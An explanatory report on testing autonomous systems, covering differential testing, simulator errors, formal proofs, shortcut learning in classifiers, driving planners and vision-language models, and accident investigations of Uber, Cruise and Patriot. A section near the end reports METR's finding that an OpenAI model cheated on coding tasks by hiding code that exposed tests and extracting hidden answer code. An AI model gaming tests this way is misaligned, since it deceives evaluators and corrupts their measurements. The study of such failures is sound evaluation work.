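When a system fails in simulation, the task may have been impossible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that checks for this. AIProbe generates varied surroundings and tasks by Latin hypercube sampling and gives each task to a separate planner, which can take the same actions as the system under test but shares none of its training. It attributes a failure to the system if the planner finds a safe solution, and to the task if the planner finds that none exists.

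The clearest result comes from a simple grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping on lava. The agent failed about 6,800 of 10,000 tasks, but none of those tasks had a safe route, and it completed all the others. When the researchers removed the information about lava from the agent's model, the agent also failed about two-thirds of the tasks that had a safe route.

They tried the same kind of sabotage on ACAS Xu, a relative of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. The system had fewer collisions when the distance to the other aircraft was missing from its inputs. The logs showed that it flew faster and covered more ground, and so got out of the way. A tester who looked only at collisions would have preferred the broken version. The exact numbers should be treated with caution because the paper gives about 54 failures for the unaltered system in one comparison and about 483 in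 another.

Mehta and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to propose situations in which the systems would probably fail. Its proposals for ACAS Xu produced about ten times as many failures as AIProbe's but covered only about one-eightieth as much of the state space. The number of failures found therefore depends heavily on where testers look, and testers can use it to compare two products only if both faced the same tests.

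AIProbe needs a simulator that always responds the same way to the same actions, so the researchers could not use it to attribute the failures of a walking robot. In a version of the game Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks. AIProbe also does not identify which part of the system is at fault. Even when the planner completes a task, the system may not have been able to, because the planner can try an action, see that it ends badly, go back and try another. If a cyclist swerves without warning, a planner that has already seen the swerve can avoid her, but a vehicle meeting her for the first time may have had no reason to. Some of the failures AIProbe attributes to a system could therefore have been unavoidable without foresight.

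### Errors in the simulator

All of these methods find failures in a simulator, and an inaccurate simulator can miss real failures or produce ones that are less likely in reality. Both happened in the ACAS X experiments. Lee and colleagues gave the aircraft perfect sensors, so the search could not find failures that begin with a bad reading. They also left out the early traffic alerts that make real pilots watch for nearby aircraft. As a result, the simulated pilots manoeuvred suddenly towards other aircraft more often than real pilots would, and these manoeuvres caused some of the near mid-air collisions.

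A search is more vulnerable to such errors than random sampling is. If the simulated tyres lose grip at an unrealistic speed, a random sample will include a few unrealistic skids, but an adversary rewarded for crashes will learn to cause skids repeatedly. Engineers can identify these false failures by trying to reproduce them on a track, but this won't reveal real failures that the simulator cannot produce.

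Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, added a further approximation by training surrogate agents to imitate the system under test, so that simulations could run faster than real time. This makes larger searches practical, but when a surrogate fails, testers still need to check whether the original software fails in the same situation.

Another approach, used by Feng and colleagues, puts a real vehicle in simulated traffic, so the brakes, tyres and computer are real. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that does this and makes the surrounding vehicles more aggressive when the vehicle under test copes well. Whether the test covers perception depends on how the virtual cars reach the software. If they arrive as entries in a list of nearby objects, the software doesn't have to detect them in camera images, and a vehicle that would mistake a grey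 mattress for wet asphalt can still pass.

### Proof in place of search

A proof covers every case, including those a search would miss. The best-known example for a neural network concerns ACAS Xu, whose developers had compressed a very large table of advice into 45 small networks, each with 300 internal nodes. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved statements about these networks, such as that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network will advise a strong right turn.

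Each node passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once we fix which nodes are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by leaving each node undecided for as long as it can and splitting the problem in two only when the equations force a choice. If it finishes, it has either proved that the statement holds for every input in the range or found an input that breaks it. It found such an input for some statements about ACAS Xu.

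Proofs like this need no operational profile, and an opponent cannot find exceptions to them. However, their scope is narrow. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advice a network gives at one instant. The failures that Lee and colleagues found in ACAS X developed over half a minute or more, through the interaction of advice, pilot delay and the movement of two or three aircraft. Every one of those failures could still involve a correct network. To prove that the aircraft never come too close, engineers must also model the pilots and the physics. Lee and colleagues note that such models quickly become too large to check exhaustively, so engineers simplify them, and the proof then applies to the simplified version.

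Later tools can handle image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, but they mainly prove local robustness, which means that no change below a certain size to a particular picture will alter its label. This is useful against some kinds of tampering, but each proof covers only one picture, and the vehicle will never see exactly that picture again. Testers would like to prove that the network recognises every mattress, but nobody knows how to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels are mattresses.

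The same obstacle affects rules of behaviour. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues found in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) that engineers could not yet turn written standards into formal specifications for a verification tool to check, and that most standards said little about autonomy. Good decisions also sometimes break the rules. The researchers give the example of a car that drives briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. A car proven never to cross the centre line would be unable to do this.

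Exhaustive methods also need a full model of the system, which outside testers lack when the software is proprietary. Proof is most practical for small components with a simple job, such as the safety subsystem that Zhao and colleagues would build without machine learning. Engineers might prove, for instance, that the subsystem always applies the brakes when the sensors report an object within stopping distance. That proof would still hold if the vehicle hit the mattress because the sensors never reported it.

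## Experiments in which systems score well for the wrong reasons

Road trials and simulator searches count a system's failures but do not distinguish among its successes. Some successes result from what researchers call shortcut learning, in which a system learns a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but need not do so elsewhere. The Department of Defense's hypothetical red-detecting component, for example, would stop a vehicle for a red umbrella as readily as for a stop sign.

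Scoring well for the wrong reasons is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), careful examination showed that Hans was relying on his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

### Recognising horses by a tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, a neural network and one using an older statistical technique, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test scores. For each decision, the researchers computed a heatmap showing how much each pixel contributed to the output. In horse photographs, the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older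 classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of these photographs carried a small tag naming their source.

The researchers then cut the tag out of some horse photographs. The older classifier could no longer recognise the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

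The ordinary test could not reveal this, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and the tag appeared with horses in both. The score was a fair measure of the classifier's performance on other photographs from that collection, but a poor guide to its performance on photographs from elsewhere.

The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes by the blue borders of their pictures. It accepted only square pictures, so the engineers had padded the edges of the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing the shortcut, and found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

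Researchers examined a network that played the video game Atari Pinball better than people do, without using the flippers. It moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would penalise the player after a few strong shoves. Here the fault lay in the scoring, which awarded points regardless of how the player got them.

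### Equal scores from different models

The tag improved the older classifier's score, so training for accuracy would favour relying on it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, in which good and bad rules score equally well. The paper calls a training process underspecified if the same data and design can produce many models with the same score on the ordinary test. Arbitrary details of training then determine which one the developer gets.

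Researchers trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on labelled photographs from ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. They found no clear correlation between a copy's score on the ordinary images and its score on the distorted ones.

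The spread depended on the distortion. It was only 0.3 points when the researchers changed the brightness, and 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Although their total scores on ObjectNet were similar, two copies gave different answers for about half of its images, compared with about a quarter of the ordinary images in the same categories.

Larger models had the same problem. Copies of a model first trained on a much bigger dataset reached 86.2%, again with a spread of about 0.1 points, but differed by 1.9 points when the researchers altered the contrast.

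D'Amour and colleagues also studied a program that detects diabetic eye disease. They made ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera not used in the training data. Accuracy varied more from copy to copy on these images than on the ordinary test, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. Their evidence from a program that diagnoses skin conditions is weaker. Accuracy seemed to vary systematically between copies for only one of the four skin types examined, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

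Underspecification matters for software updates as well as for first approval. If the delivery vehicle's developer retrains the perception software on the same data, the new version may get the same test score but perform much worse with a dirty lens.

### The coin at the end of the level

An autonomous system can learn the wrong goal and still pursue it skilfully. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually passed the coin and went on to the end.

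The researchers argue that this kind of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do much more harm than one that gets stuck.

The agent's behaviour was consistent with at least two rules, "go right" and "go to the wall". To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different wrong rules, and the agent's play on the training levels did not reveal either of them.

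More varied training corrected much of the fault. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent, trained only with coins at the end, learned to pursue the coin correctly after further practice without any reward on the altered levels. In each case, the researchers already knew about the fault when they applied the remedy.

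### Planners that needed no camera

In 2023, two teams showed that a driving planner could match leading systems without any view of the road. The test used nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded driving scenes. Given a recorded moment, a planner proposes a path for the next three seconds. It scores well if the path stays close to the one the human driver took and does not run into anything. Engineers call this open-loop testing because the planned path never moves the car, so even a bad plan has no effect on the next recorded moment.

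Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a small network whose 21 input numbers gave the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's path was on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD-Base, a leading planner that uses cameras. Its collision rate was slightly higher, 0.19% against 0.14%, but that difference came from only two or three of 4,819 cases.

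The recent positions also came from a human driver, so they might have contained part of the answer. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed them and got much the same result with a planner they called Ego-MLP. They also measured how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road.

| Planner | Cameras | Average distance from human path | Collisions | Paths crossing the kerb |
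|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.6% |
| VAD-Base | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.5% |
| VAD-Base with blank images | No | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.7% |
| Ego-MLP | No | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.9% |
| Straight on at current speed | No | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.6% |

A planner could score well on the test without a camera. About 74% of the data was straight driving, where keeping the same speed and direction is usually enough. The car's motion also reflected what the human driver had seen, so if she had begun to brake for a cyclist, the planner could simply continue braking.

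The turn command gave the planner more information about the path it had to predict, because the command came from the recording of that path. If the recorded car moved more than two metres to the left during the next three seconds, the planner received the command "turn left". Adding this command cut the error of Zhai and colleagues' planner from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

The measures were crude. A path half a metre too far along the lane and one half a metre too close to the kerb counted as equally wrong. The collision check divided the road into half-metre squares, and Zhai and colleagues found that it classed about 2% of the human driver's paths as collisions, although she had hit nothing.

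Li and colleagues' kerb measure revealed some problems that the older scores had missed. In their tests, UniAD's optional final step, which adjusts its path to avoid other road users, cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised kerb crossings from 1.7% to 7.8%. A system can also score well on the kerb measure for the wrong reason. When the researchers gave VAD-Base a speed reading of zero, it planned almost no movement and so rarely crossed the kerb.

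Li and colleagues describe VAD-Base's planning as largely unaffected by blank images, but its collision rate rose by almost two-thirds, so it would be too strong to conclude that the cameras did nothing. Zhai and colleagues call their own planner an impractical toy that could not drive in the real world. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing as quick and useful, and attributes the misleading scores to the choice of test data and measures.

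### What later driving benchmarks changed

NAVSIM, a later benchmark, excludes scenes that a car could handle by holding its velocity. It scores planners on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort in a four-second simulation, rather than on distance from the human path. On the first version of NAVSIM, a planner given only the car's motion and a command scores 66.4 out of 100, while the best planners with cameras score about 94.

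That closed the known shortcut, and in *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) looked for another. When they removed the planner DrivoR's camera view of the scene, its score fell from 93.7 to 72.9. They then gave it stored camera information from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot, which included the road layout and how crowded the place usually was, but nothing about the traffic in front of the car. The score rose to 91.1, higher than those of several recent planners that could see the scene.

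Caution is part of the explanation. The planner with memories drove more slowly, especially where traffic was usually dense, and a slow car meets few hazards in four seconds. As on nuScenes, the car's initial motion also showed when the human driver had begun to brake. *Vega* (2026), which describes another planner, also criticises NAVSIM's first version for favouring risk-averse driving, but does so to explain that planner's lower score.

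In NAVSIM's second version, the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, but the planner with memories still scored close to the original. Its score fell much further on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with longer routes and 44 kinds of interactive scenario. In a closed-loop test, the planner's choices move the simulated car, and the planner must deal with the results.

These findings show that even a score of 91 on NAVSIM is weak evidence that a planner responds to the traffic around it. DrivoR scored higher with its cameras, so the findings do not show that it ignores them. Ordinary entrants could not have used the same method, because NAVSIM does not supply the car's exact location and the researchers had to add it.

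### Answering driving questions without a picture

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and produce text. Engineers are exploring them as a way to make driving systems explain their decisions. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) gave six of these models yes-or-no questions about road scenes, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights.

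Two of the models, PaliGemma and SmolVLM, each answered 66.7% of the questions about bad weather correctly. PaliGemma was about equally accurate whether the right answer was yes or no. SmolVLM strongly tended to answer no, so it was right 86% of the time when the answer was no but only 44% of the time when it was yes. A car that relied on SmolVLM would miss more than half of the cases where the right answer was yes, and the overall score would not show this difference between the two models.

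When the researchers replaced the pictures with blank ones, the models still gave confident driving decisions. Adding artificial fog, rain or snow to a clear scene often left the answers unchanged. The models also did little better than chance when a question contained "not", although rewording a question without changing its meaning rarely affected the answer. All six models were open-source, had two to eight billion parameters and had no special training for these questions, so the results may not hold for larger or purpose-built models.

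Benchmark designers can check in advance whether the wording of the questions reveals the answers. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) removed the images from 2,991 questions and gave the text to a model that was allowed to abstain. It abstained on 2,884 and answered 3.3% correctly. But in one small group of questions it was right 52% of the time, probably because the wording suggested the answer.

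### One set of runs, three results

Software agents can also score well for the wrong reasons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

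METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests it was supposed to pass. In another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these runs:

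- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.
- If they count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours.

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of its prompts and tasks may affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication, but METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

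### Could better tests replace inspection?

Researchers exposed several of these faults by changing an input and watching the output. They moved the coin, cut out the tag, pixelated the photographs and blanked the cameras. This suggests that testers need better black-box tests rather than access to a system's internal workings. Google similarly claimed in 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input and output testing.

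Good evidence supports the objection. D'Amour and colleagues needed only outputs to show that copies of a model differed. Some tests also require no theory about what might be wrong. A tester can blank the cameras without suspecting a particular fault, and new photographs of horses from another source would have lowered the older classifier's score even if nobody had noticed the tag.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call Google's claim unsubstantiated. They argue that a system has so many possible inputs that black-box testers must guess which ones matter. Suppose a tester lists 100 cues that might mislead a vehicle. The list may not include the cue that matters. Changing the cues one at a time takes 100 tests, but changing every pair takes 4,950 and every set of three takes 161,700.

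General-purpose tests miss specific shortcuts. Blanking the whole picture would not have exposed the horse classifier's reliance on the tag, because a sound classifier would also fail with the horse removed. Lapuschkin and colleagues knew to cut out the tag because heatmaps had drawn their attention to the corner, and Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had trained the agent with it in one place. NAVSIM's designers checked for the shortcut that earlier work had exposed, but a different one remained.

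Testing on fresh data avoids the guessing, but only if the data resembles the conditions of use and includes enough of the cases that matter. It can reveal a drop in the score but not the reason for it. Casper and colleagues add that developers who know the tests can correct a system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

In METR's case, a tester who recorded only which tasks the model passed would have reached the estimate of over 270 hours. Some of the cheating was visible in the code the model submitted. An outsider could therefore have found it without access to the model's internals, but only by examining how the model passed the tasks.

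Inspection can also miss problems, as the blue borders showed. A heatmap gives only a suspicion, which the researchers had to confirm by changing the picture, but it helps testers decide which changes to try. Casper and colleagues argue that information about how developers built and trained a system helps testers in the same way. For example, if the delivery vehicle's training records show that every mattress lay on dry asphalt in daylight, the tester knows to put one on a wet road at dusk.

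## What accident investigations found inside the decision process

Accident investigators have only one run to study, so they cannot expose a shortcut as researchers can, by changing an input and running the system again. They rely on whatever the system recorded about its decisions, together with video and physical evidence of what happened.

### Four explanations for one crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was still under development, so Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

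Early press reports suggested that the sensors had detected the woman but that the car had taken no evasive action. While the official inquiry was still under way, Sparrow and colleagues at IDA listed some possible reasons:

- Perception had labelled her as something harmless, such as a plastic bag.
- Perception had misjudged where she was in relation to the road.
- Reasoning had predicted that she would be out of the way before the car arrived.
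- The system had recognised the danger but left the response to the operator, because it raised so many false alarms.

IDA offered these only as speculation.

### What the car recorded

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

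| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
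| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Too late to steer around it; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

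The software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, but the changes of label probably did more harm than any single label. The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a typical goal for its type. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane, for example, would normally follow the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. An unknown object had no typical goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The woman was walking across the road, but the software kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

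According to the NTSB, the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian.

These records support parts of several explanations on IDA's list. The perception system misidentified the woman, but as a vehicle or a bicycle rather than litter. Nothing in the timeline suggests that the sensors put her in the wrong place. The reasoning system got her path wrong by predicting that she would stay out of the car's lane, whereas IDA had suggested it might have predicted that she would cross in time. In the last 1.2 seconds, leaving the response to the operator also played a part.

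Testers could have missed the fault if they had examined perception and reasoning separately. The prediction software might have passed a test that gave it labels that stayed the same, and a test of labelling would have recorded some errors without showing that each change of label erased the object's history.

### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity) or braking that built up faster than a set limit. It then held back the brakes for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

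If the car could still avoid the collision within its braking limits after that second, it would brake. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

A rough calculation suggests that the one-second delay was not the main problem. When the delay began, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that instant would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But the software also limited how fast braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. The software had first detected her 4.4 seconds before the delay began, but had not recognised an emergency until then.

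Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. If the press accounts of the Teslas that hit parked fire engines were right, ignoring stationary objects on radar was a similar trade-off. Both designs reduce needless braking, but unless the driver steps in, the car is more likely to miss a real obstacle or respond too late. Sparrow and colleagues argue that until engineers can reduce both kinds of error enough, the design that gives the driver the least to do will generally not be the best.

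The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensor performance, so the results are probably optimistic. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

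### The person meant to intervene

A camera facing into the car showed that, while the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video, and that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months earlier.

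The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It put the operator's failure ahead of the software's because it reasoned that a system under development can be expected to fail, so the risk depends on the safeguards around it. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. An engineer deciding what to repair could reasonably use the same data to name a different main cause.

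The test record gave little warning. Uber's fleet had already driven that 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times. Uber's records from September 2016 to March 2018 listed 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them. The test car hit something in only two, once when it struck a bent bollard and once when the operator swerved away from oncoming traffic and hit a parked car.

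Before the crash, testers might have exposed the fault without looking inside the software, by pushing a dummy and a bicycle across a closed road at night and watching what the car did. But they would have had to think of this test, and they would still have needed the logs to discover that the software was discarding the object's history.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is useful evidence that the repair addressed the fault, but much weaker evidence of how the software would handle other situations, because the engineers already knew what had happened in this one.

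### A frontal collision recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath.

The taxi's software detected the collision but misjudged where on the car it had occurred. A bystander might have concluded that the taxi hadn't noticed the collision at all. Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired, that traces the error.

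1. When the software detects a collision, it works out which side of the car was involved from the last tracked positions of nearby objects.
2. Just before this impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could see only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.
3. It recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact called for a milder response, which was to pull over to the outermost lane.
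4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane. However, its map had the edge of that lane wrongly labelled, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.
5. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi moved off again. It reached 7.7 mph.

The car eventually stopped for an unrelated reason. The pedestrian's body resisted its motion and made a wheel spin, and the software stopped the car because the wheel speeds didn't match. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

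Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Like Uber's software, Cruise's had lost its steady classification of the pedestrian, but this did not affect its response after the collision because Cruise had designed it to treat any unidentified object it hit as a person. The response resulted from the error in position. IDA had proposed this kind of error as an explanation for the Uber crash, but Uber's logs did not support it.

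Koopman questions the taxi's decision to move at all before a person had checked the scene. Remote staff connected to the taxi within about five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. He suggests that criticism of Cruise taxis for blocking traffic might have encouraged designs that cleared the road quickly. This is a guess about motive, but a taxi that stays still to avoid injuring someone underneath it can obstruct an ambulance.

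### Whether the taxi could have stopped in time

Investigators can agree on what a machine recorded and still disagree about whether it performed acceptably. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. Exponent estimated that a human driver at night would need two to three seconds to react to such an unexpected hazard, and a little over one second more to brake. It therefore concluded that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided her.

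The same analysis found that the taxi could have avoided her completely if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent the command to brake about half a second after she landed. Koopman stresses that the collision was therefore physically avoidable. This is correct, but the calculation leaves no time to react to her landing. To be sure of stopping, the taxi would have had to respond to an earlier warning.

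The taxi had the information for such a warning. It was tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and 4.8 seconds before its own impact, its predictions of their paths were consistent with a collision between the two. But the software only checked whether either would enter the taxi's path, not whether they might hit each other.

Exponent says a collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted when the Nissan struck the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking figures, because 2.9 seconds is more than twice the time the taxi needed to brake to a stop. The public version omits much of the surrounding analysis, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

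Koopman also points out that the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it correctly predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. In his view, a California rule that drivers must slow down for people in crosswalks still applied, and accelerating left less time to deal with a surprise. He objects that Exponent judges the taxi as a highly capable robot at some points and as an ordinary driver at others, and the logs cannot show which standard is right.

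Cruise paid for the analysis, and Exponent's assignment did not include reviewing the company's safety systems and culture. Koopman recommends assuming that the published material shows Cruise in the best possible light. Cruise published the analysis together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators. Smith (2024) observes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors.

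Control of the recordings also mattered in the first days. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before the taxi hit the pedestrian. Its staff said they had played, or tried to play, a longer version for regulators, but poor internet connections may have interrupted it, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of failing to disclose what had happened.

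### Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects in the air and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an analysis for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that the system had classified one of them, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile.

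The wrong labels were so dangerous because each one put a friendly aircraft into a category that the Patriot batteries were there to shoot down. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, says that Patriot's job in Iraq was to destroy ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, so a correctly labelled aircraft was not a target.

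Errors of this kind could be very rare and still kill people. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot units had observed each of the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. At a rate of one dangerous misclassification per million observations, the Army should have expected two or three. The batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles in the same period. The Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, so Patriot did very well if judged only by its results against missiles.

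Human crews were supposed to catch mistakes, but Patriot worked largely automatically and the Army had trained them to trust it. Hawley argues that as Patriot became more automated, crews went from operating it to supervising it, but their training and procedures did not change to match. Designers gave little thought to which tasks remained for people or whether people could do them. He describes a culture that emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." A crew trained this way would be unlikely to question a label, even though doing so was the main thing it could contribute.

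According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), another reason was that the officers who controlled Patriot engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined.

Other protections were also weak. The electronic system that aircraft used to identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries had limited access to information from other radars. The Defense Science Board gives these problems at least as much prominence as automation, while Hawley concentrates on design, training and the crews' role. The accounts are compatible, but the evidence does not show how much each factor contributed. The Board says investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes, and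 its full report is classified.

Patriot also complicates the case for looking inside a system, because the Army needed to act on its existing test results more than it needed a new way of testing. Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and crew training did not cover the test results.

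The Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, but recognised that the automatic design would be needed in heavy missile attacks. A crew that stops to check each label might save a friendly aircraft but respond too slowly to several missiles at once.

### What one accident can establish

With good enough evidence, an investigation can distinguish between explanations that fit the same observed behavior. In Tempe, the NTSB could follow the software's labels and predictions over fractions of a second and compare them with the operator's gaze. The system's log alone would not have been enough, because it recorded a bicycle or an unknown object in the road, and investigators needed independent evidence to know that this was a woman walking. In Iraq, investigators often lacked the data for such a detailed reconstruction.

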